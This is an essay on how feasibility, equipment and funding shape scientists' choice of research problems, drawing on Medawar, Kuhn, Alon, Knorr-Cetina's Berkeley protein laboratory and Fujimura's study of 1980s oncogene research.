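# How feasibility and available tools shape which research problems scientists choose

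## Why feasibility enters into the choice of research problems

Problem choice is the decision about what a scientist or research group will work on next. Any laboratory can think of more questions than it has the people, money or time to pursue, and philosophers, historians and sociologists of science have tried to explain how it chooses among them. One explanation is that scientists first ask what matters, to theory or to the public, and then look for the means to study it. The other is that they start with the instruments, materials, skills and money they have, and choose among the problems these allow them to study. Most researchers probably recognise both in their own work. It is harder to say how far the available means determine what a whole field learns, and whether it is a mistake for a field to let them.

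### Importance or solubility

Textbooks tend to imply, without arguing for it, that importance comes first. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2018), in *From ideas to studies*, note that most epidemiology courses and textbooks teach methods as if the researcher already had a question. Philosophy of science has a similar gap. According to *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences*, accounts of science as problem-solving begin roughly where the problems already exist. Borg (2020), in *Science, Labor and Scientific Progress*, argues that traditional philosophers of science describe progress as growth in theoretical or empirical knowledge and neglect know-how, although tools do much to determine what scientists can do.

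Explicit advice often puts importance first too. *Ten Simple Rules for Doing Your Best Research, According to Hamming* reports the mathematician Richard Hamming's view that anyone who wants to do great work must work on the important problems in their field, and that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems he thinks are unimportant.

Peter Medawar, a British immunologist and Nobel laureate, wrote in a 1964 book review, reprinted in *The Art of the Soluble* (1967), that if politics is the art of the possible, research is the art of the soluble. He argued that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." As Taylor (1991) quotes him in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, he concluded that some of the most important problems in biology had not yet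 reached the agenda of practical research. He also warned that dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers, according to Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist*. His rule therefore has scientists exclude the problems they don't think they can solve and choose the most important of the rest.

Hamming is closer to Medawar than the bare rule suggests. He did not count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important problems, because nobody has a reasonable way to attack them, and in his usage a reasonable attack is what makes a problem important. The evolutionary biologist George Williams likewise said in his answer to Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998) that a problem has to be soluble before it can be scientifically important. Once solubility is part of what "important" means, nobody can ask whether scientists gave up importance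 for solubility, so it is clearer to keep the worth of an answer separate from the chance of getting it.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that feasibility shapes which problems whole scientific communities take up. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called research within a paradigm "normal science", a paradigm being the accepted achievements from which members of a field learn their trade. He compared the problems of normal science to jigsaw puzzles, which need not show an interesting picture but must have a solution. Pieces mixed at random from two boxes do not test anyone's skill, because they may have no solution. A cure for cancer and a lasting peace fail as puzzles for the same reason, however pressing they are. On Kuhn's account, a paradigm gives a community a criterion for choosing problems that it can assume have solutions, and to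 a great extent the community accepts only these as scientific. A paradigm can even cut scientists off from socially important problems that they cannot state with the concepts and instruments they have.

Kuhn thought that scientists are attracted to problems where they can anticipate the result but not how to reach it. He did not think they look for the easiest work, since they regularly reject routine measurements with an existing instrument, even when the data would be just as significant as those from a more admired project. Natural scientists, unlike engineers and many doctors, can consider which tools they have when choosing a problem and need not choose one just because it is urgent. Kuhn expected this freedom to help them solve problems faster than social scientists who defend their topics by their social importance.

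Mayo (1996), in *Ducks, rabbits, and normal science*, recounts that this picture left the philosopher Karl Popper aghast, because he took it as a call to give up critical discussion and accept a single paradigm without question. His worry was about theories, but it also applies to instruments, because a group that takes up only the questions its instruments can answer gets few chances to find out what those instruments miss. Neither Medawar nor Kuhn measured the effect of feasibility on problem choice. Medawar offered a working scientist's maxim, and Kuhn offered historical examples, largely from physics and chemistry. These make it plausible that feasibility shapes choice, but they don't show how often or how strongly.

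### The basic terms

A "doable" problem, to use the sociologist Joan Fujimura's term, is one that a given group can finish with the methods, staff, money and audience it has or can get. The same problem may therefore be doable for one group but not another. *From 'making lists' to conducting 'well-rounded' studies*, a paper on soil microbial ecology, splits the judgement into two parts. Researchers ask whether they can get the people, materials and time now. Groups without stable funding often trim the problem to fit the size and length of a competitive grant. Researchers also consider how the project will affect their careers, asking how risky it is and whether it will yield papers soon enough to keep them competitive.

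Tractability is how much progress a unit of effort produces on a problem, regardless of who works on it. A tractable problem can still not be doable for a laboratory that lacks a machine the work requires. A research tool is anything reusable that reduces the money, time or effort an experiment takes, including organisms, reagents, datasets, software libraries and instruments.

Choosing problems for their feasibility risks the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easiest instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there, despite knowing that they fell elsewhere. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, traces the joke to at least the 1920s and applies it to how biologists pick genes to study. The joke is a little unfair as a model of research, because scientists usually don't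 know where the answer is. If there are enough places it could be, starting with the easiest to search may be sensible.

The problems a group can study in artificial intelligence depend partly on its access to models and its computing budget. The models behind chatbots are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning is further training that adjusts them for a narrower purpose. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output; they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Anyone can download, run, inspect and alter the weights of an open-weight model. API access means using a model through its developer's servers, usually by sending and receiving text, without access to its weights or activations.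 Compute is the amount of processing an experiment needs or a group can afford, and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or processor-hours. A group with API access and a small budget can study how a model answers questions, but it needs more than that for interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations.

### Value, chance and cost

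In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) plots problems on two axes, feasibility and interest. He measures feasibility by the expected time to finish, which depends on the researchers' skills and the laboratory's technology. Interest is the increase in knowledge that the project should bring. He rules out any problem if another is both more feasible and more interesting. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, and choosing among them requires deciding how much feasibility to give up for more interest.

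A simple way to make that trade is to multiply the worth of a solution by the chance of reaching it and divide by the cost. The figures below are invented, and the units of worth are arbitrary.

| Problem | Worth if solved | Chance of success | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5% | 1 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 90% | 1 | 1.8 |
| A, with a new tool | 100 | 30% | 1 | 30 |

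Without the tool, B is the better choice because it returns 10 on average for each unit of effort, while A returns 5. This is true even though a solution to A would be worth five times as much. A scientist who picks B is considering both the worth of a solution and the chance of finding it. A becomes the better choice once its chance of success passes 10%, because 100 times 10% equals B's return. A tool that raises that chance to 30% makes A's return three times B's, though the worth of both solutions doesn't change.

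Preferring feasible problems becomes an error when people ignore how much each problem is worth. A group that ranked the problems only by chance of success would start with C and get less than a fifth of what B returns. Critics have accused researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend) of this kind of mistake. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Alon thinks many current projects are both difficult and not very interesting, partly because researchers assume that hard problems are good ones.

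A field can also go wrong when every group chooses sensibly for itself and nobody builds the missing tool. Suppose the tool for A takes 3 units of effort to make. A laboratory that builds it and then attempts A spends 4 units for an expected return of 30. The same effort on problems like B would have an expected return of 40, so the laboratory should not build the tool. But if ten laboratories each have a problem like A and can share the tool, together they spend 13 units, 3 on the tool and 10 on the problems, for an expected return of 300. The same effort on problems like B would bring 130. The tool is well worth building for the group, but a laboratory that builds it alone does worse than if it had worked on B. Each laboratory will therefore sensibly continue with B unless a funder pays for the tool or the profession rewards toolmakers, so a missing tool is partly a result of earlier choices.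 Borg's account of progress makes this more important, because he attributes much of progress to a loop in which new knowledge goes into new instruments and the instruments then yield more knowledge.

Risk similarly makes some problems better choices for a field than for an individual. Suppose a cheaper tool raises A's chance of success only to 15%. A's expected return is now 15, which is higher than B's, but anyone who attempts it still has an 85% chance of failing. If ten groups try ten independent problems like this, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%, so the attempts are worthwhile for the field. A doctoral student with a single project may reasonably decline. Alon advises beginning students to choose an easy problem, which gives them quick feedback and confidence, and to move towards more interesting problems later.

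Another defence of B is that it is a step towards A. Visionlearning's *Ideas in Science*, a teaching text, explains Medawar's phrase in roughly this way: problems such as curing cancer are usually too difficult to solve directly, so the skill lies in finding questions that scientists can solve. If success on B would raise A's chance of success from 5% to 15%, B's expected value rises by 5 (half of 10% of 100), provided that somebody then attempts A. That is a large increase, but B's defenders need evidence that solving B would help with A, because it is easy to claim that almost any small problem leads to a bigger one.

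The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the numbers it requires. An estimate of A's chance of success might be "somewhere between 3% and 15%", a range that includes the break-even point and so doesn't settle the choice between A and B. People who own a tool may also overrate the problems it suits. The calculation is still useful for locating a disagreement, because two people who disagree about A and B may differ about what the problems are worth, how likely they are to be solved, or whether anyone could build something that changes that likelihood.

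### Three points at which tools act

Tools can influence which problems a group starts on, which projects continue, and which results other scientists take up. Their influence is most visible at the start. The guide *Research Methodology* tells students to estimate roughly the cost and time before they begin, and to check that their own department has the equipment and materials. Clinical researchers learn the acronym FINER, for feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant, though feasibility may come first only to make the acronym pronounceable.

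Feasibility also affects which problems researchers keep working on, though this is harder to see. Alon describes a phase called "the cloud", when experiments stop working and the assumptions behind them look wrong. Researchers in the cloud may notice a new problem in the materials at hand, and he thinks they can reasonably switch to it if it is more interesting and more feasible than the original. A group might therefore start with an important question and end up with one that suits its equipment, without ever deciding to prefer feasible problems.

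Whether a result is taken up depends on what other people can do with it. Kuhn writes that some eighteenth-century experimenters measured electrical attraction with devices like the pan balance, but their readings were neither consistent nor simple, and contemporaries paid them little attention. Coulomb had a theory that told him what to expect, so he could design apparatus that gave results others could use. In computing, Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

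Each point calls for different evidence. Notebooks, grant applications and observers in the laboratory can show why a project began. Publication counts can show what others took up, but they are little help in studying abandoned projects, which often produce no paper. Even successful papers are poor evidence of motive. Vandenbroucke and Pearce recall Medawar's charge that almost all scientific papers may be a kind of fraud, in the sense that they leave out the thinking that led to the work.

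To show that tools steered a field, we need evidence of what its scientists would have studied with different tools. Showing that they had an instrument and worked on problems that suited it is not enough, because scientists also build and buy instruments for problems they already care about. Better evidence comes from cases where a tool reached only some groups, or arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the problems it made feasible. The groups without the tool then give some idea of what the others would have studied without it.

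## A protein laboratory in 1976–77: starting from what is at hand

In 1976 and 1977 the sociologist Karin Knorr, who later published as Knorr-Cetina, spent a year watching scientists at work in a large research institute in Berkeley, California, mainly those who studied plant proteins. She described what she saw in the paper *Tinkering toward Success* (1979) and the book *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981). The scientists often took up a piece of work because a facility, a sample or a method was available, and she argued that research ordinarily proceeds this way.

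### A year in the laboratory

In a laboratory ethnography, an observer spends months in a laboratory recording what scientists do and say. Anthropologists had long studied distant societies this way, but according to Knorr-Cetina, in *New developments in science studies* (1983), sociologists only began studying scientists that way in the late 1970s, in California. In a later essay, she wrote that studying laboratories instead of experiments shifted attention from methodology to the equipment and practices that surround an experiment.

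Knorr-Cetina says in *Social and Scientific Method* (1981) that she combined participant observation of the protein research with interviews of scientists in other groups at the institute. She also read grant proposals and quotes the laboratory's official protocol book. Her printed interviews include marks for inaudible words and notes on when a scientist turns to the blackboard, so she presumably taped at least some of them.

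These records include details that scientists tend to leave out of their publications. In one protocol entry, a technician describes waiting for two liquids to separate and seeing only a murky boundary, "possibly imaginary", before particles clogged the filter. An observer can also ask scientists why they used a particular machine while they still remember the reason. The scientists' answers were often mundane. One explained certain measurements by saying that the machines were nearby and "very easy" to use.

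A single observer who spends a year learning how one laboratory works can't easily tell which of its practices other laboratories share. She also sees only the choices that come up while she is there.

### Working back from the means to the problem

The institute had a laboratory that could produce, modify and test proteins in large volumes. It had good equipment and its own technicians, led by an experienced older technician known as extremely reliable and clever. Hardly anyone elsewhere could do this kind of work. Scientists worked hard to get access, and Knorr-Cetina reports that they "eagerly picked up or invented" research that required the laboratory. *Tinkering toward Success* describes how two scientists, D. and K., struggled over the laboratory, and how the outcome determined what D. could test.

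The word "invented" matters because it means the facility came first and the scientists devised projects to suit it. If they had only moved existing projects into a better laboratory, the facility would have made their work cheaper or larger without changing its subject. The struggle also shows that a problem can be doable for one scientist but not for another in the same building, depending on who controls the equipment.

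A newly bought electron microscope, which was rare and expensive, attracted the scientists in a similar way. Those who controlled these facilities worked just as hard to keep others out, knowing that a scarce resource becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. The microscope is weaker evidence about problem choice, though, because scientists may want one for a question they already have.

Materials, like machines, could suggest a problem. *Tinkering toward Success* describes how a remark that a heated protein "looks just like sand" led to an experiment challenging an existing explanation, the dilution theory. Knorr-Cetina also watched a scientist handle six protein samples before measuring them. They had all gone through the same standard treatment but felt different, which made him suspicious of the treatment. He varied it until the samples felt alike, then used the resulting measurements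 in a paper disputing a method that scientists had used almost universally for at least thirty years. Six months earlier, a student had helped him with the same kind of experiment, but he could not make sense of the student's data because he had "never looked at the stuff" himself.

In another of the 1979 episodes, scientists ignored a toxic compound until a colleague offered a method. The method improved their chance of making progress, though the compound was presumably just as toxic before. The same change made problem A worth attempting in the previous section's invented figures.

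Scientists can also find a method in a paper on another subject. To recover protein from plants, they had to precipitate it (make it come out of solution as a solid), generally with heat. One member of the group needed a large amount of protein for feeding tests on rats. His plant material yielded little, so heating enough of it would have used an enormous amount of energy during an energy crisis. He came across a paper mentioning that ferric chloride effectively precipitated proteins from waste water at low temperature, and he promptly started experimenting with it. He already needed to recover protein, but he took up the new question of whether ferric chloride would work on plant material because he had found a likely solution in the paper.

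Knorr-Cetina compares this way of working to tinkering, a term she takes from the biologist François Jacob, who had used it to describe evolution. A tinkerer looks at what is lying around, sees what he could make with it, and adjusts his plans as he goes, instead of starting with a complete design and ordering the parts. The scientists she studied likewise began with an asset or a likely solution and worked back to a problem that it fitted. She calls this opportunism, a word she uses to describe the process of research and not the character of the people doing it. She says some of them may have been irrational, unsystematic or mainly interested in their careers, but the word doesn't imply that they were.

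Medawar advised scientists to set aside problems they can't solve, whereas Knorr-Cetina's scientists got some of their problems from the means of solving them. A group that works this way can end up with a problem it has never compared with anything more important, because it makes that comparison only if somebody lists the alternatives. The problem could still be a good one, but we can't tell that from its availability.

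### Choices after the work has begun

Local resources kept shaping the research after a project began. The institute ran "service" laboratories that carried out standard chemical analyses. Knorr-Cetina saw one scientist build a whole paper on the properties of proteins almost entirely from tests supplied by a service laboratory and others. He told her that he would have picked completely different tests if he had had to do or supervise the work himself. The division of labour at the institute therefore partly determined what the paper was about, though this isn't clearly a case of the streetlight effect, because he didn't say that the other tests were better.

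Scientists at the institute could get funds for an expensive instrument more easily than the same amount for a student or technician, so they often preferred methods that relied on instruments over ones that relied on people. According to Knorr-Cetina, the institute ended up with too much apparatus, some of it almost unused. Local employment rules also prohibited testing after 4:30 p.m. or at weekends, so the scientists froze and stored their samples in ways that their papers didn't always mention.

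The reasons scientists gave for their choices could change from one step to the next. In the ferric chloride experiments, they preferred a filter to a centrifuge because the filter used less energy. When the filter didn't work, they used the centrifuge and justified the choice by saying that it was available and adequate. A larger change took place in a project that started with a practical question, whether plant proteins were suitable for people to eat, and turned into basic science. The scientists added the proteins to small test breads. The scientist in charge wanted as much experimental control as possible, so he used only the few ingredients he considered absolutely essential. He spent six months on breads that nobody would have considered food except in a famine.

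From cases like these, Knorr-Cetina concludes that nobody can divide research into a part where scientists' surroundings influence how they define the problem and a part where they carry out a standard inquiry free of that influence. Local circumstances can affect any choice, so the topic is still changing during the work, and a project's official topic may be a poor guide to what its scientists are finding out.

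The test breads and the paper built on service tests support this well, but some of her other examples don't. When a device for measuring density broke, a scientist spun his material in a centrifuge and calculated an approximate density from the change in volume. Another borrowed a pressure meter to find out how much gas a substance could absorb. Neither scientist changed his question. Choosing a topic and carrying out the research often overlap, but we can still tell many changes of method from changes of problem. Most of her examples of available equipment seem to be changes of method, so she has fewer cases of resources shaping the choice of problem than her general argument suggests.

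Conditions outside the institute also influenced the research. Northern California was in the third year of a severe drought, and a chemical engineer who was testing foam instead of water for treating plant surfaces told Knorr-Cetina that his first reason was to save water. Her 1983 review adds that funding agencies help define research problems as well as set priorities. In the proposals she read, scientists and funders worked out what the problem was and how to turn it into research through many small revisions. Joan Fujimura later grouped influences like these into three levels of work (the experiment, the laboratory and the wider social world) and asked how scientists fit the levels together.

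### Two other laboratories in California

Other observers were doing similar studies at about the same time. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) drew on two years that Bruno Latour, a French philosopher, spent with a group studying brain hormones at the Salk Institute in La Jolla. Michael Lynch, a sociologist, observed a university neuroscience laboratory in Irvine.

Equipment and circumstance were prominent in both. Knorr-Cetina reports that Latour and Woolgar took the word "circumstances" literally, to mean whatever stands around, and that they described the mass spectrometer as a piece of furniture that incorporates much of an earlier field of physics. The machine identifies substances by the masses of their molecules or fragments, and a biologist who uses it therefore relies on choices that physicists made long before. Lynch attended to the scientists' preoccupation with making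 things work and to the troubles that arose as they tried.

Latour's notes also record how a routine test can prompt an experiment. One scientist shouts to ask whether any clinical group has reported that tumour cells produce a certain substance. A colleague remembers a conference abstract but isn't sure that biological activity was tested directly. The first scientist suggests trying it on "next Monday's bioassay", a test that measures a substance by its effect on living material. The exchange takes less than a minute. If a bioassay hadn't already been scheduled, they might only have talked about the published work.

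Both studies support Knorr-Cetina on the importance of local circumstances once research is under way. They add much less on her claim that scientists work back from a resource to a problem, because neither was mainly about how scientists come by their problems. Latour and Woolgar wanted to explain how a laboratory turns a tentative statement into an accepted fact. In their sketch of an ordinary day, the work follows a puzzle that somebody has already chosen. They do argue that scientists choose one line of work over another as an investment in credibility, since credible results bring money and positions that can be used to get more results. But this explains choice by the expected reward, and a scientist could pursue credibility with almost any equipment. Lynch, as Knorr-Cetina describes his work, was mainly interested in how scientists talk about artefacts (effects produced by the procedure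 and not by the thing under study) and how they reach agreement.

### How far the evidence goes

Knorr-Cetina studied only one institute, and it may have been unusually favourable to her argument. It emphasised the practical relevance of its research and had service laboratories, a baking laboratory and surplus instruments. Scientists there could probably change topic more easily than astronomers who had waited years for a telescope. In the 1983 review, she replied that other studies had found the same thing. She compared six, including her own, whose subjects ranged from cell biology in Britain and Germany to the chemistry of liquids that don't mix and the ecology of mammal reproduction. Perhaps their most consistent finding was that laboratory choices depended on local circumstances.

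That makes it unlikely that Berkeley was an isolated case. We still don't know how common the pattern is, because nobody chose the six sites as a sample of science, and all six observers used a method well suited to finding local detail. Knorr-Cetina asked whether ethnographers might find recurring patterns if they compared different laboratories, and admitted that they had not yet explained how scientists settle on one option in practice.

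A year of observation also leaves no record of the problems that nobody considered. We know that scientists picked up research because it needed the large laboratory, but not what they would have done without it. They might have studied something different, or the same proteins more slowly and in smaller amounts. The institute may also have built the laboratory because its scientists already wanted to do large-scale work, in which case their interests partly shaped the facility.

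Constructivists, as sociologists with Knorr-Cetina's outlook call themselves, can answer that rejected options are often visible in the laboratory. The scientists compared the filter with the centrifuge in her presence, and one of them told her that he would have run other tests. This is a fair answer for choices between methods, but it helps much less with choices between whole problems, because people seldom discuss a problem that their equipment has never led them to consider.

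Knorr-Cetina wanted to show that the natural sciences are more like the social sciences than people assume, and evidence of improvisation helped her case. She argues from examples and doesn't count how many projects began with an available resource, so a reader can't tell how many began with a question that somebody thought was important. She defends the finding by saying that the ethnographers had not wanted it, and that any who hoped to find a neat set of factors behind laboratory choices were quickly disappointed. She also points out that the scientists themselves explained their results by local circumstances. This persuades me that she didn't invent the pattern, but it is weaker evidence of how common the pattern was, because scientists who expect to talk to a sociologist about circumstances may well remember more of them.

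### Chosen problems and constructed facts

Alongside her account of opportunism, Knorr-Cetina made a much bolder claim. She argued that scientists construct the objects they study instead of describing a nature that is already there. Their animals are specially bred, their chemicals purified and their instruments manufactured, and every result depends on a series of choices that could have gone differently. She thought science's success could be explained without assuming that its results match an order that already existed.

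The claim about problem choice doesn't depend on this. A scientist may measure something only because the machine was nearby, and the measurement can still be right. Local choices do affect what a number means. Knorr-Cetina saw scientists measure the volume of heated samples immediately. Colleagues from another institute objected because the volume changes as the samples cool. This is a reason to report when the volume was measured, but it doesn't support the idea that the volume is a social product.

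Her own cases also include times when the material did not behave as the scientists hoped. They had good local reasons to prefer the filter, but it failed. In another interview, a researcher explained why he had seen a peak in data that most people would have drawn as straight lines. He and his colleagues then checked that the differences were real, using techniques that included magnetic resonance and X-ray diffraction. Those who think science describes the world will see this as an ordinary test. A constructivist can rightly reply that the instruments embody earlier scientists' choices and that people still had to agree on what the readings meant, but this doesn't explain why different instruments should give consistent results.

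Some reviewers accused Latour and Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* of radical subjectivism, and Lynch rejected the word "constructive" because he associated it with a subjective position. Knorr-Cetina answered that scientists distinguish facts from artefacts by physical work, such as trying to replicate a finding, and that sociologists should study how they do it. She accepted that ethnographers still had to address what their results implied about knowledge. Jonas Salk, who founded the institute that Latour observed, wrote in the book's introduction that many details of his own work didn't fit their account, though he thought scientists should encourage such studies.

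Knorr-Cetina doesn't think that equipment determines what scientists do, even when they are choosing problems. In her view, nobody can predict the outcome from any single circumstance, because people negotiate, improvise and sometimes work around what they lack. One chemist or engineer may see an opportunity in a machine that a colleague overlooks.

Her evidence does not show that the Berkeley scientists were wrong to be opportunistic, since a nearby instrument or a ready-made test may well have been the sensible choice. The institute's budget is more troubling, because if money for machines is easier to get than money for people, the institute will accumulate idle equipment even if each scientist chooses sensibly.

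Scarce equipment can also make mistakes harder to correct. Havstad and Brown, in *What STS and Philosophy of Science Can Offer Each Other*, argue that philosophers of science should return to *The Manufacture of Knowledge* because they have concentrated on discussion and neglected its material costs. Anyone can criticise a paper, but testing its claims may require the same enzyme or an instrument that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. At Berkeley, a scientist kept out by those who controlled the large laboratory could still read its papers but would have struggled to repeat the work.

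## Oncogene research in the 1980s: problems supplied with their methods

The Berkeley scientists who controlled the large protein laboratory worked hard to keep other people out. A few years later, biologists who studied cancer genes instead gave away materials, wrote down methods and suggested experiments for others to do, and their approach spread quickly through American cancer research. Joan Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) describes how it spread. Until 1986 she interviewed scientists, technicians, students, research administrators and the managers of a biotechnology company. She also watched people work in university and company laboratories, took part in courses on tumour biology, and read the field's manuals and supply catalogues.

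An oncogene is a gene that helps turn a normal cell into a cancer cell. According to the theory Fujimura studied, normal cells already contain precursors of these genes, called proto-oncogenes, which agents such as chemicals, radiation or viruses can trigger.

### Three levels that have to fit

Knorr-Cetina's opportunists started from what was at hand, and Fujimura asked what else a group needs to finish a project. In *Constructing Doable Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), she defined doability as a fit between three levels of work. These are the experiment, which is a set of tasks; the laboratory, which is a bundle of experiments plus all the other work people do there; and the social world, which includes other laboratories, colleagues, sponsors and anyone else concerned with the same family of problems. Fujimura, Star and Gerson repeat the definition in *Méthodes de recherche en sociologie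 des sciences* (1987).

In an invented example, a biotechnology company wants an antibody (a protein that sticks to one particular target) against the protein that an oncogene produces. In the experiment, the antibody has to bind that protein without binding similar ones. The laboratory needs people who can grow the cells that make the antibody and who have time away from the company's other projects. Outside the laboratory, the managers have to expect a product they can sell, such as a test for tumours. The scientists will probably also want work that could interest a journal, since Fujimura found that biologists in companies still built their careers on publications. If the managers decide that hospitals won't buy the test, the project ends even though the antibody works. The scientists might save it by offering the antibody to other researchers as a laboratory reagent. They would then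 have a different customer and different things to check, which would slightly change the research problem.

Finding that second customer is articulation work, the planning and coordination that brings tasks, people, materials and sponsors together. Fujimura took the idea from the sociologist Anselm Strauss, who points out in *The Articulation of Project Work* (1988) that everyone on a project does some of it, and that secretaries on research projects do a great deal without much credit.

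Money helps with this work, up to a point. Fujimura and colleagues report that scientists with plentiful resources can more easily set up a doable problem when something unexpected happens, while those short of resources have to reorganise their work and, with it, the structure of the problem. But Strauss describes a well-financed artificial intelligence programme, studied by Susan Leigh Star, whose leader let each researcher carve out a problem and work on it alone. Some then had trouble fitting their work back into the main project.

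Cancer researchers ran into a poor fit at every level. Molecular biologists once had to separate pieces of DNA by weight in a centrifuge, which Fujimura reports took "golden hands". Few people attempted experiments that required this separation until they could buy electrophoresis equipment, which separates the pieces by drawing them through a gel with an electric field. In another case, the experiment was possible but the laboratory lacked the skills. A senior investigator who had studied how radiation transforms cells wanted to know whether it did so by altering proto-oncogenes, so he sent his student to a nearby laboratory to learn the methods.

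The tumour virologists, who studied viruses that cause cancer, had found viral genes that transformed cells in a dish and caused tumours in laboratory animals. But they could not attribute any naturally occurring tumour in animals or people to those genes, and this caused trouble with their sponsors. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, had paid for most of the work through a programme it set up in 1964 on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers. A review committee severely criticised the programme in 1974, and the institute broke it up in 1980. Many virologists then moved to the related genes in normal cells, including human ones, which gave them an answer for sponsors who asked what their research had to do with human cancer. They changed problems because the old one no longer had an audience willing to pay for it, not because their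 instruments had failed.

### How the methods became easy to buy

Until the mid-1970s, nobody could test a theory of human cancer at the level of DNA. Molecular biologists worked mainly on bacteria and other simple organisms. In 1973 some of them joined DNA from a bacterium to DNA from a more complex organism, and by 1977 they could put a piece of foreign DNA into bacteria, grow the bacteria to make copies of it, and read its sequence. These basic methods of recombinant DNA were at first useful mainly to the specialists who had developed them, because an ordinary cancer laboratory would have needed new skills, new staff, and materials that were hard to buy.

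Over the next few years, the specialists and their suppliers turned much of this skill into products that laboratories could order. In 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading centre of molecular biology, published a manual of step-by-step recipes. Companies such as New England Biolabs sold the enzymes for cutting and joining DNA by mail, so laboratories no longer had to purify their own. A machine that made short stretches of DNA to order appeared in 1981, and by 1984 biotechnology companies were running seven models that were more reliable. Machines that automatically read DNA followed in 1986. By then, Fujimura writes, machines routinely did sets of tasks that had once counted as thesis problems.

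The methods had become easier to learn even before the machines arrived. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a way of sequencing DNA, liked to tell of a student with no sequencing experience whom he asked to work out the structure of a bacterial gene. The student read about 1,000 bases (the units of the DNA code) in seven months, checked them against the opposite strand, then sequenced the rest of a small ring of bacterial DNA in another six months.

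A laboratory that bought all this would have known how to clone a gene, but not which gene to clone or why a cancer researcher should care. Oncogene theory answered both questions. Virologists had reached the theory by studying viruses, while molecular biologists such as Robert Weinberg had reached it by moving DNA from tumour cells into other cells to see whether it transformed them. Weinberg and his colleagues then argued that both groups had found the same class of genes. The two groups went on to claim that research on these genes would explain, at the molecular level, what other specialists had found about chemicals, radiation, hormones and heredity.

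The breadth of that claim made the theory useful to people who had never worked on it. Someone who studied chemical causes of tumours could keep studying the same chemicals and ask whether they acted on a proto-oncogene. In a 1983 review, the virologist J. Michael Bishop proposed similar questions for medical geneticists, epidemiologists and even evolutionary biologists. Fujimura says that such questions had three advantages, which match her three levels: scientists could investigate them with recombinant DNA methods, laboratories already had the resources or could import them fairly easily, and the answers would satisfy important audiences. The theory's promoters had done much of the articulation work before the newcomers took up these questions.

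They also supplied the genes as probes, pieces of DNA that stick to a matching sequence and so let a researcher find one gene among the thousands in a cell. One oncogene researcher told Fujimura that requests for his group's probes had kept a technician busy full-time. The group eventually gave its probes to the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit organisation that stores biological materials, and anyone could then order them for the cost of maintenance and shipping.

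To test whether its chemicals altered a cancer gene, a laboratory that had spent ten years painting them on mice had to choose a gene, obtain a probe for it, cut up DNA from tumours and healthy tissue, compare the two, and decide what a difference meant. By 1984, researchers could choose from the theory's short list of genes, get the probe by post from the collection, and follow the manual to make the comparison with enzymes from a catalogue. If the tumours had extra copies of the gene or an altered version of it, researchers could use the theory to explain why that was interesting, and grant reviewers were probably already familiar with the theory.

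Removing several obstacles at once can help much more than removing one. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 70% chance of working, and fails if any step fails. Its chance of success is about 17% (0.7⁵). A new instrument that raises one step to 95% increases that chance to 23%, while raising all five steps to 95% increases it to 77%. These figures are invented, and real steps are unlikely to be independent, but the same effect may help explain why a theory that came with methods and materials could spread much faster than a good new machine alone.

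Fujimura calls this combination a standardized package. The package also became cheaper as more people used it. Once the methods were routine, suppliers could sell to many laboratories, and their lower prices attracted more. Stephen Turner founded a company, Oncor, to sell oncogene materials, and admitted that he was gambling on a link to clinical use that was still unclear. His customers at first were basic researchers, and Fujimura saw a well-worn photocopy of an Oncor advertisement taped up beside a graduate student's bench. She argues that by 1984 scientists were taking up oncogene research mainly because so many others already had.

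### What the funding figures show

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which include the NCI, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects worth $103.2 million in 1987. The number of projects rose twelvefold and the funding almost nineteenfold, so average funding per project grew from about $102,000 to $159,000.

Those figures probably exaggerate the change. The NIH had no oncogene category before 1983, so earlier work on the same genes must have appeared under other headings, and the first year's count may have missed projects that nobody had yet labeled. Once the word "oncogene" attracted money, applicants also had a reason to use it. In Fujimura's longer series, which avoids the worst of these problems, NIH support for genetic manipulation in cancer research rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987, about a twelvefold increase.

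Even the longer series depends on what people decided to count. Vincent DeVita, the director of the NCI, told Fujimura that his institute had $198 million in molecular genetics in 1984. That is slightly more than the entire NIH recorded for genetic manipulation in cancer research three years later. Relabelling can't explain the new companies and jobs, so the expansion was real, but its exact size is unknown.

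DeVita had his own reasons to favour the word "oncogene". He told Fujimura that nobody in Congress understood "molecular genetics", but that he could get congressmen's attention by telling them they carried genes believed to cause cancer. Oncogenes also helped him defend the virus programme, which had cost almost $1 billion. Finding cancer genes in human cells made the spending look worthwhile, even though the programme had started from a different idea about human cancer.

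In 1983 DeVita told the journal *Nature* that the NCI had cut chemotherapy by about 30% in six years, and that it would have to cut more work because its budget was unlikely to grow. Oncogene research probably didn't cause these cuts, since they began around 1977 and the NIH recorded only $5.5 million of oncogene projects even in 1983. DeVita, who had helped to develop combination chemotherapy, said the institute had made the cuts on scientific grounds, because there were "some things we didn't need to do any more". Fujimura adds that other fields fell behind simply because Congress didn't increase their budgets while oncogene research expanded. That seems likely, but she doesn't give those fields' budgets, so we can't tell which of them fell furthest behind.

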